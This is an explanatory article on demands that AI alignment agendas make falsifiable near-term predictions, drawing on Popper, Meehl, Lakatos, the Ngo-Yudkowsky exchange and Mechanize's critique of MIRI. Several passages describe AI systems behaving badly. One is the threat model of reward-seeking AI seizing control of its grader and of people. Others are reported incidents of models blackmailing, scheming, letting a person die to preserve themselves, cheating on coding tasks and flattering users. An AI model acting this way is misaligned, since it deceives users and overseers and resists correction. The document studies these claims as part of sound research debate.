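# Requiring falsifiable near-term predictions from alignment research agendas

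## What the requirement asks of a research agenda

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users want. Much of it is about systems that nobody has built yet, so its claims are hard to check. Some critics and some alignment researchers therefore want to require advance predictions about current or next-generation systems from anyone who proposes a line of alignment work or describes a way AI could cause a catastrophe. Others could then check the predictions and show when they are wrong.

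Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a researcher fears that this training teaches reward-seeking, a tendency to do what the model believes its grader will score highly, even against what users or developers want. She argues that a far more capable reward-seeking AI would seize control of its own scoring, and of any people in a position to interfere. A critic asks what that implies for next year's models. She predicts that in tests where the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another, models with more reinforcement learning will side with the grader more often, and that by next December they will do so in at least a third of cases. The critic then asks whether she would drop the theory if the share were still 2% after a tenfold increase in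 training, or would answer that the models were not yet capable enough.

Her argument is a threat model, an account of how AI development leads to a particular catastrophe, including the mechanism that causes it. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on a forum where alignment researchers often publish, credits Rohin Shah with the view that a threat model ideally combines a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks), and the risk model explains how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. A research agenda is a programme of alignment work with a stated problem, a method and a reason to think the method will help. If the researcher making this argument also proposes hiding all information about the grader from models in training, and explains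 why that should stop them learning to aim at it, she has an agenda as well.

The systems she worries about are superhuman, meaning that they would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and research. No such system exists, so nobody can test a safety method on one. Waiting for one is a poor plan if the threat model is right, because the first failed test might also be the catastrophe. Even measurements of present models are crude. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that its measurements of alignment focused on "relatively surface-level properties". Researchers can look for early signs, which are observations of current or next-generation systems that a threat model makes more likely. They disagree about how much can be learned from such signs. An optimist might hold that whatever aligns a slightly weaker system will align a superhuman one,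 while a December 2023 LessWrong post by Thane Ruthenis is titled "Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment".

### What makes a prediction a test

The demand is much older than AI. Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that scientists, unlike other theorists, take the risk of making claims that future observations might show to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his well-known contrast between physics and psychoanalysis. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's mechanics gave different figures for how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars, so Arthur Eddington's measurement during a 1919 eclipse was bound to contradict at least one of them. Popper thought psychoanalysis took no such risk because it could explain opposite behaviors, attributing one man's drowning of a child to repression and another's rescue of the child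 to sublimation. The AI company Mechanize makes the same criticism of well-known arguments for AI doom in an essay. Popper still allowed that untestable ideas can be useful and that people may later find ways to test them.

A failed prediction is also harder to interpret than the eclipse example suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields an observable prediction only when combined with other premises, called auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", as Duhem wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

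The psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, wrote it as a formula. Let T be the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions, C the conditions of the experiment and O the observation:

(T and A and C) → O

If O does not occur, all that follows is:

not-T, or not-A, or not-C

Meehl's illustration is an experiment on whether social fear affects visual perception. The experimenter picks introverted young men by questionnaire, and an attractive, hostile assistant tries to make them anxious. Their perception does not change. The theory may be wrong, but perhaps the questionnaire does not measure introversion, or the assistant did not make the men anxious, or she did not follow her instructions. Meehl argued that the same problem is less serious in physics because physicists have well-tested theories of how their instruments work. In psychology, the auxiliary assumptions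 are often as doubtful as the theory being tested.

Alignment researchers are more like the psychologists. The reward-seeking prediction holds only if the models are capable enough to work out what the grader will reward, the test scenario looks real to them, and the developer has described the training accurately. If any of these conditions isn't met, that could explain a result of 2%.

Blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper judged such rescues by whether the new assumption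 generates new falsifiable predictions. Both assumptions met that standard, even though the one about Vulcan was false. By the same standard, "the models were not capable enough" is a fair reply if the researcher also names the level of capability at which the sign should appear, so that she can't give the same reply every year.

Imre Lakatos, who taught in Popper's department at the London School of Economics (LSE), thought that scientists were right to be stubborn. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (LSE transcript), he proposed judging whole research programmes over time instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive if the theory keeps leading them to unexpected facts, as when Halley used Newton's theory to calculate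 when a comet would return, and it came back after both men had died. It is degenerating if they only make up explanations for facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose bold early predictions failed and whose supporters then explained each failure after the event.

Advance predictions and retrodictions differ partly in timing. Someone records an advance prediction before observers look for the result, while a retrodiction explains facts that people already knew. Retrodictions can also support a theory. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades when general relativity explained it, and most of them thought this counted in Einstein's favour, since he had built the theory to solve other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos accepted an amendment to his definition of a novel prediction so that it would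 include this case.

Lakatos also asked for leniency towards young programmes, which he said "may take decades before they get off the ground". Copernicus's theory is an extreme example. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, when their instruments had become good enough. Alignment researchers cannot count on that much time if superhuman AI is a few years away, and Lakatos never said when leniency should end, which limits how much his advice helps here.

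Meehl offered a way to think about how much a successful prediction supports a theory. Suppose he has a theory of the weather and predicts that it will rain at some point next April. If it does, nobody will be impressed. If he predicts rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days and is right, people may still put it down to luck. If he correctly names the seven days, they will begin to take an interest, and if he also gets the rainfall on each day roughly right, they will think his success strongly supports the theory. A risky prediction, in this sense, is one made in advance that would probably fail if the theory were false. The likelihood ratio quantifies this by dividing the probability of an observation if the theory is true by its probability if the theory is false. For rain at some point in April, the ratio is close to 1.

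Predictions that name only a direction are usually easy to get right. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on Meehl's 1990 paper of that name, quotes his evidence. When Meehl and a colleague tested every possible pairing of 45 variables, 92% of the pairs showed a statistically significant relation. Even the shop courses that boys preferred in high school were related to the Lutheran synod they belonged to. A theorist who predicted that two of the variables would be related would very probably have been right. The notes also compare two predictions about an outcome that can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The prediction "above 0" covers half the range, and "between 0.1 and 0.3" covers a tenth of it. If the result is 0.4, the vague prediction is right and the precise one is wrong, yet Meehl would have thought better of the theory behind the precise one, which missed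 by a twentieth of the range. "Models will deceive people more as they become more capable" is a vague prediction of this kind, and it would be weak evidence for a threat model if it came true.

### Four versions of the demand

People who want predictions from alignment researchers may be asking for different things. The mildest request is to state what would change your mind. Lakatos liked to ask Marxists this question, though he conceded in the LSE transcript that it would have stumped some Newtonians too. In alignment debates, a good answer names a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. But a crux may be impossible to resolve until superhuman AI exists, so a researcher can fully meet this request without making a prediction that could fail in the next year.

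Asking for dated predictions closes that gap. *AI Governance*, a research agenda, recommends forecasting events that are publicly observable and specified well enough that nobody argues afterwards about whether they happened. The events should also be reasonably probable in the near term, ideally close to 50%, because forecasters learn little from a list of events that each had a chance below 1% and did not occur. This is compatible with Meehl's call for predictions that would be improbable without the theory, as long as observers are undecided about the theory. For example, if the grader result has a probability of 90% when the reward-seeking theory is true and 10% when it is false, someone who gives the theory even odds will expect the result with a probability of 50%, and the likelihood ratio is 9.

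A stronger demand is that researchers should lose credibility when their predictions fail. Duhem's problem then affects careers, because the researcher will want to blame an auxiliary assumption and her colleagues must decide whether to accept that explanation. Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* argues that defending a theory after a failure is rational only if the theory already has "money in the bank" from earlier risky successes and near-misses. A new agenda has no such record, so Meehl's policy would deny it the protection that Lakatos wanted new programmes to have.

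Under the strongest version, funders would refuse money to any agenda that states no predictions. A researcher with ten failed predictions would stay eligible, while a colleague who declined to make any would not. Lakatos resisted tying his judgements to money at all. His friend Paul Feyerabend had put a dilemma to him, which is still unresolved according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If calling a programme "degenerating" is a reason to defund it, funders will end some programmes that would have recovered; if it is not a reason for anyone to do anything, the label seems useless. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising grant-givers, and that members of a degenerating programme had only to admit its failures honestly.

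A research programme that has been judged degenerating can recover, as a case from Lakatos's own circle shows. In 1974 one of his disciples, with his active encouragement, argued that the programme that explained group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported huge gains in scores from one generation to the next, far too fast for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

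### Predicting a danger and predicting that a method works

Each of these demands can apply to predictions about a danger, which come from a threat model, or to predictions about a method, which come from an agenda. A prediction from a threat model might be that models will side with the grader in a third of cases. A prediction from an agenda might be that hiding information about the grader during training will halve that share, including on tests the developers had never used before. If the method worked, that would not show that the danger would have grown into a catastrophe. If it failed, that would not count against the threat model, and might count in its favour if the researcher had argued from the start that easy fixes would not hold.

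Sometimes the danger does not appear in current models, so the method has nothing to work on. Researchers can train a model to have the problem, but they then rely on a further auxiliary assumption, that the artificial problem resembles the one they fear. Agendas that aim at mathematical proofs also fit the requirement awkwardly, because a critic can refute a purported theorem with a counterexample without waiting for next year's models. Such an agenda could, however, predict that trained systems will satisfy the theorem's assumptions closely enough for its conclusion to apply to them.

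Predictions about whether a method will work can fail to settle disputes about superhuman systems. Suppose one person thinks that hiding the grader will work indefinitely, and another thinks it will fail once models can infer what the grader rewards. Both expect it to work on next year's models, so even a precise forecast that comes true has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question that divides them.

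## Advance prediction versus explanation after the fact

In 2021 the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent most of an hour arguing by text chat over whether a theory of how powerful AI will behave should have a record of successful predictions. Ngo thought the lack of one was a serious warning sign. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thought Ngo was asking for the wrong thing.

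They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes how an ideal decision-maker chooses. She gives every possible outcome o a number for how much she wants it, its utility U, and estimates how probable each outcome is if she takes a given action a. The expected utility of the action is the sum over all the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

She then picks the action with the highest total. If a gamble gives her a 50% chance of something worth 10 and otherwise nothing, its expected utility is 5, so she prefers it to getting something worth 4 for certain.

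People who violate expected utility theory can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap his fruit for one he likes better. After three swaps, he has the fruit he started with and is three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky concludes that any system good enough at difficult tasks will choose roughly as the theory describes, whether or not it thinks in those terms. This matters for his threat model because an AI that plans towards outcomes has a reason, for almost any goal, to keep itself running and gain power.

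### Ngo and Yudkowsky on expected utility

Ngo first asked Yudkowsky how much the predictive successes of economics counted in favour of the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because natural selection shaped humans for life on the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. Ngo replied that he wanted, rather than evidence in general, predictions that someone had made using the theory and that had then come true.

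Yudkowsky replied that a theory such as expected utility theory rarely makes new predictions, because people usually know what it predicts already from common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who hears that this means orgasms will say that everyone knew that already. Yudkowsky thought this sceptic had missed that, without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted things associated with rolling down hills. Ngo agreed that most of a good theory's predictions are already known, but said that people had also used the theory of evolution to make a range of new ones. He expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought.

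Yudkowsky then offered two predictions. The first was that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are. The second was that people will want some things more than others, and will prefer actions likely to get them the things they want a lot. Ngo could not count the first as a success yet, and nobody doubted the second. He said it would be very strange if a theory with such strong claims about things nobody can verify did not help people understand anything they can verify now.

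Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes the same kind of claim about both. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another way that bypasses it. Ngo objected that any theory can do this with facts people already know. Yudkowsky said that was true only if someone derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly was exactly what they were disputing.

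Ngo is right about this, and it explains why timing matters. A perfect reasoner could work out what a theory implies without being swayed by knowing the answer, so it would give old facts and new ones the same weight. But a person who already knows the result can pick auxiliary assumptions that lead to it, often without noticing. Writing the prediction down first prevents this. It also helps people who can't follow the derivation. In a later comment, Ngo said that Yudkowsky should of course trust his own intuitions, and that the question was what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb them.

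Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theory lacked a good record of advance predictions. He said he would love to have one, but implied that this was unrealistic. He argued that researchers have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and already know how both turned out. They can reason carefully about what a theory implies for those two, or they can profess humility and rely on some other theory that they haven't stated. Ngo thought that having so little data made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about the two examples.

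Yudkowsky also asked what novel prediction had ever come from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer, though he thought counting them would be too easy. Ngo found these examples better than nothing but still fairly unsatisfying.

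Near the end Yudkowsky argued that people often have to act without a well-tested theory. If he were lost in a forest, he would try to work out which way was north and walk that way, with less confidence than if he had a map, rather than announce that he needed a forest theory with experimental support. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it was relevant to consider the weaknesses of whichever theory implied that they were lost.

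The forest argument works against anyone who would ignore untested theories, but Ngo was asking how confident to be in them. Earlier in the conversation, he had asked Yudkowsky for the probability that some unexpected development would save humanity. Yudkowsky said it was below 10%, which is a confident estimate for someone relying on untested theories. His main reason was that people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of such a development.

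Yudkowsky had relied on an unstated assumption earlier, in debates with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008. He concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses the added intelligence to improve itself again. AI then became far more capable in a different way, as developers trained neural networks with much more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument had been about a different subject and still stood, because self-improvement would take over once an AI was smart enough. Ngo said the argument had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such premises explicitly. If he had been required to record predictions in 2008, he would have had to say how he expected AI to progress before self-improvement began, which would have made the premise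 much harder to miss.

### Crisp abstractions and metaphors

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in writing, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI reprinted their comments in the log of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical claim that astronomers used to find Neptune, while probability theory is more like arithmetic, which nobody expects to yield such discoveries. He thought Ngo should be asking how anyone knows that a real thing is close to the abstraction. Asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful mathematics would likewise have been confused, because the question was whether it described the planets.

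Ngo said he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense. The financier George Soros has a theory of "reflexivity", about how investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. If Soros said the theory predicted some event, Ngo could not tell whether the prediction followed, because the concept is not well enough defined outside special cases. He felt the same about Yudkowsky's account of planning. The most reliable remedy would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction, but that was difficult, so Ngo asked for impressive advance predictions as a backup. These would help him distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors, much as a bet helps distinguish what someone expected from what they made up afterwards. He put evolutionary theory halfway between probability theory and Newtonian mechanics, since it is partly a new abstraction and partly a new empirical truth.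 He warned that people who extend it to "cultural evolution" can easily apply it in a confused way.

Yudkowsky's distinction holds for the mathematics, which no experiment could refute. But his threat model also needs the claim that training will produce AIs whose choices fit the theory closely enough to make them dangerous. That claim is empirical, like Newton's theory of gravity, and advance predictions could help answer Yudkowsky's own question of how anyone knows that a thing resembles the abstraction.

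Human beings are also a messier data point than he needs. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that the theory forbids. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice implies:

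0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million)

The second choice implies the reverse, so no set of utilities can justify both. The precise version of the theory therefore makes risky predictions about people, and some of them fail. Those failures don't refute the loose version, that people want some things more than others and try to get them, but nearly every other account of human behaviour implies it too.

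John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave an example in the comments of what Ngo had been asking for. A bacterium can often make the same chemicals by several routes, and can turn A into B as well as B into A. If both reactions use energy, it should not run them at the same time. Wentworth generalised this into a prediction that he had not seen anyone test: at any moment, biologists could assign a value to every chemical in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If there were exceptions, he would expect biologists to find that the cell was using the resources for something useful that they had overlooked. If they looked and found nothing, he would count that as a very big strike against the theory. This defence meets Popper's standard because the excuse can turn out to be false. Ngo called the example very useful. If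 the prediction held up, it would show that the theory is definite enough to apply outside economics, though it would be little evidence about what training does to a neural network.

### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. By their count, the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong motives contains roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

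The three men run Mechanize, which builds training environments intended to help AI automate work. The book argues that nobody should build the kind of AI that such work leads towards, and the essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The essay's argument may still be sound, but the three men have a financial reason to want it to be.

Their demand is more modest than the title suggests. They ask for a theory supported by evidence, and accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. This is close to what Ngo wanted in 2021. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theories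 were compatible with the new evidence all along.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly words are little evidence of what is going on inside it, because developers trained it until it came across as friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing the chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AIs. It does show, however, that if friendly behaviour counts for so little, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to name some behaviour that would count for more.

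The essay is also too quick to say what the opposing theory predicts. It says that Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. The critics derived this prediction themselves, but the book is about AIs that become powerful enough to succeed, and it isn't obvious that much weaker ones should already be plotting.

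Barnett and colleagues have a rival theory. They argue that natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They therefore expect developers to get roughly the motives they train for, just as children who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will usually come to condemn it too. When a reader reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that developers do not control each parameter in any useful sense. The commenter said that developers choose a simple measure of success and a standard rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA, and see what works.

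Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI do not seem to have published a direct reply to the essay. A LessWrong user reposted it with objections inserted in the text, under the title *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Barnett had made the same charge before, however, and had discussed Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out. Others defended it with examples, such as a weak chess player who can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win. One participant better explained when the answer works, using the example of an astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the earth. The astronomer may be unable to say what colour it is, but can say where it will appear in the sky before it arrives. Knowing an endpoint usually lets someone predict some of what happens on the way, though not all of it.

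Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection, that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict the same things until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other, and this is no more the fault of one than of the other. Martin Randall, another commenter, countered with the example of the Second Coming. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would disprove the theory that he never will, but a day without his return would not disprove the theory that he will come one day. Kokotajlo replied that each such day would still be slight evidence against the theory that he will come, since that theory gives some probability to a return on that day.

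Kokotajlo's point is a fair warning to Mechanize. Like the two people who disagree about hiding the grader, optimists and pessimists may expect the same of next year's models, in which case the lack of a failed prediction is no reason to favour either side. Kokotajlo still thought it reasonable to trust forecasters less if they avoid committing to predictions. He rated MIRI above most prominent commentators on AI in this respect, though below some others who worry about AI risk.

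### What older arguments implied about GPT-4

The claim that MIRI's theories failed to anticipate friendly chatbots has a longer history. In a well-known essay written before GPT-4, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because you forgot to say that you wanted her alive and unhurt. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what users meant, even when they worded their requests badly. Some people concluded that MIRI had wrongly expected AI to lack common sense.

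Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful version of the case. He distinguished two tasks. The first is to specify human values by producing an explicit function that people can use to evaluate outcomes about as accurately as an average person would. The second is to make an AI care about maximising that function. Barnett granted that MIRI had always thought the second task was hard, and had never claimed that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand people. But he argued that MIRI had also thought the first task was hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly done it, since anyone could ask it which of two outcomes was better and get a sensible answer.

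He supported this with quotations. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room as a pretty realistic depiction of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This suggests he thought AI would master language only shortly before it became dangerous. Bensinger has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

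But Barnett also quoted a 2017 MIRI research agenda that supports the other side. Six years before GPT-4, MIRI wrote that developing a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals is not enough, because its developers must also build it to pursue them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because developers must get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions does not achieve this. He compared GPT-4's good judgement to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be needed if such a machine could be built but should not make anyone more hopeful of building one. He also admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and regretted that nobody had therefore written the necessary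 disclaimer in advance. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. He said his point was about a function that people can consult, which is more than an AI's private understanding.

Barnett seems to be right that MIRI presented specification as a serious difficulty, and Yudkowsky seems to be right that MIRI's pessimism did not depend on it. The dispute lasted so long partly because phrases such as "human values" covered both specifying what people value and making an AI care about it. If MIRI had written in 2016, "Before AI can do science as well as people, no AI will judge everyday outcomes as reliably as an average adult," GPT-4 would have been strong evidence against that prediction, and nobody would have needed to interpret a story about a burning building. If MIRI had instead predicted that AI would manage this early, and added that this would not show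 that the AI cared, critics could not have called the point an excuse. Neither prediction would have settled whether GPT-4 does care, or whether a much more capable successor would continue to behave well.

Barnett asked Soares to predict something that people can do and that AI models would be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect upcoming models to come up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want after careful reflection. This is an advance prediction, but Soares said that it was only loosely related to the ability he cared about, and that passing the test would not mean a model had solved alignment.

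Soares had left himself more open to refutation in an earlier discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, when the leading model was still GPT-3. Christiano pointed to old comments in which Yudkowsky doubted that an AI weak enough to be safe could tell which consequences people care about. For example, people would want to know if a plan for rescuing a grandmother destroyed her music collection. GPT-3 could already make such judgments. Soares agreed that it could, but read the old argument as a claim about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want. He complained that people looked at what had happened and said their model had predicted it, when few had named particulars beforehand. He then said he did not think language models would get as far as fully automated programming of complex projects like Twitter, and would be surprised if they did. Coding agents have since cast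 considerable doubt on that expectation.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, went further than Barnett. In a discussion after GPT-4's release, someone told him that pessimists and optimists would probably make the same short-term predictions, and he responded by listing ways in which pessimistic theories had been wrong. If specifying human goals is laborious and fragile, getting GPT-4 to help people should have been intractable. If it is very hard for an AI to reason about its own future behaviour, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible training examples against written principles, should have gone badly, but it worked pretty well. If a single unified goal is the simplest thing for neural networks to learn, ordinary networks with broad training should already have one, and he thought they did not.

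The list is useful because it links each theory to something observable, but most of it has the fault that Ngo found in Yudkowsky. When Turner wrote that these theories "naturally" predict the failures, he already knew that the failures had not happened. A pessimist can reply that nobody was worried about reflection as crude as self-assessment during training, and we can't settle the dispute from any earlier document.

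One item differs from the others because Turner said he had predicted the results in conversation with the same person, who had expected the opposite. The results came from his work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. He said he had got the idea from shard theory, his account of how training forms values. He took the results as evidence against the view that intelligence is a package deal, meaning that nobody can remove the dangerous parts and keep the useful ones. Because the two had disagreed beforehand, the result is much harder to explain away. But the package-deal view is about far more capable systems, and it is unclear how much steering a present-day model reveals about them.

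Another participant in that discussion said he was not changing his mind much, because things had gone basically as he expected. He thought that training on human feedback would break down in AIs that are highly agentic, opaque, and well aware of their own situation, and that the failures would not look like a stupidly literal chatbot. He did describe the conditions under which trouble should start, but he gave no date and no way to measure "highly agentic", so he could say for years that each new model had behaved as he expected.

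### Alien drives or human ones

The second dispute is about misbehaviour that did occur. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give six examples. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to let a person die to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, xAI's chatbot, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, and contrast that theory with the theory that making AIs nice is easy.

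Barnett and colleagues think every item on the same list fits a "human drives" theory better, since Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs with similar morals should be too.

Each side has refuted only a weak version of the other's view. The six cases are evidence against the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice, but they aren't evidence for alien drives over human ones. The behaviour in these cases looks human, but that doesn't prove human motives caused it, because a model that has learned to imitate human text might misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever its goals.

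The cheating is especially weak evidence for any recent theory because researchers knew about this sort of behaviour before MIRI existed, as a forum user pointed out in a comment on the essay by Barnett and colleagues. In a 1998 experiment, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Anyone who predicted in the 2000s that AIs would exploit flaws in their rewards was right, but researchers had already seen it happen.

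Later evidence about the blackmail has not settled the matter either. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Barnett and his co-authors could say that the behaviour came from human writing, as they would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that Anthropic tried to train a helpful assistant and got a model that resorted to blackmail, like an AI in science fiction, and that this is what they mean by saying developers don't get what they train for.

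Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien. One candidate comes from the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares observe that current AIs act in alien ways when given exotic inputs such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. The essay dismisses this because nobody should expect a superintelligent AI to operate among inputs that someone chose to confuse it. To avoid this objection, a believer in alien drives might predict that models free to choose what to read or do, with no one trying to trick them, will seek out things that no person would want, and will return to them even after developers train against it. A believer in human drives might predict that bad behaviour will resemble conduct common in the training text, and that it will decrease when developers change the text.

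If they had written this down before the six incidents, a result could have counted against one of them, but it would not have settled what happens when a model becomes far more capable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay answering Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a reason to think that human-like motives might last. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so training can build motives out of them, whereas natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness. The essay concedes that a model could understand these concepts without being moved by them.

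Even if the evidence clearly favored human drives over alien preferences, that might not be very reassuring. Another commenter in the same forum discussion of the Mechanize essay called the alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, and that person's preferences would be entirely human and probably selfish.

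## How much a failed prediction should change a belief

Two people can agree that a theory's prediction failed but disagree about how much that should lower their confidence in the theory. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives an exact answer if they can agree on a few numbers.

Take the researcher who predicts that models will side with the grader over the user in at least a third of cases by next December. Call her theory of reward-seeking T and the early sign E. Someone who sees the sign should then believe the theory with this probability:

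P(T given E) = [P(T) × P(E given T)] / [P(T) × P(E given T) + P(not-T) × P(E given not-T)]

P(T) is the probability assigned to the theory before the test, and P(not-T), the probability that it is false, is 1 − P(T). P(E given T) is the probability that the sign appears if the theory is true, and P(E given not-T) is the probability that it appears if the theory is false. The top of the fraction is the probability that the theory is true and the sign appears, and the bottom is the total probability that the sign appears. If the sign does not appear, the same formula works with not-E in place of E.

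### The same failure with different numbers

Suppose the critic gives her theory a 30% chance of being true. He gives the sign a 20% chance if the theory is false, since models might side with the grader for some duller reason, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted. The researcher says that if she is right, the sign has a 90% chance of appearing, and he accepts this. If December comes without it, his belief should be:

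(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%

If the sign does appear, his belief should be:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

Had she given the sign a lower chance, the same results would have moved him less:

| Chance of the sign if the theory is true | Belief if the sign is absent | Belief if the sign is present |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 66% |
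| 30% | 27% | 39% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |

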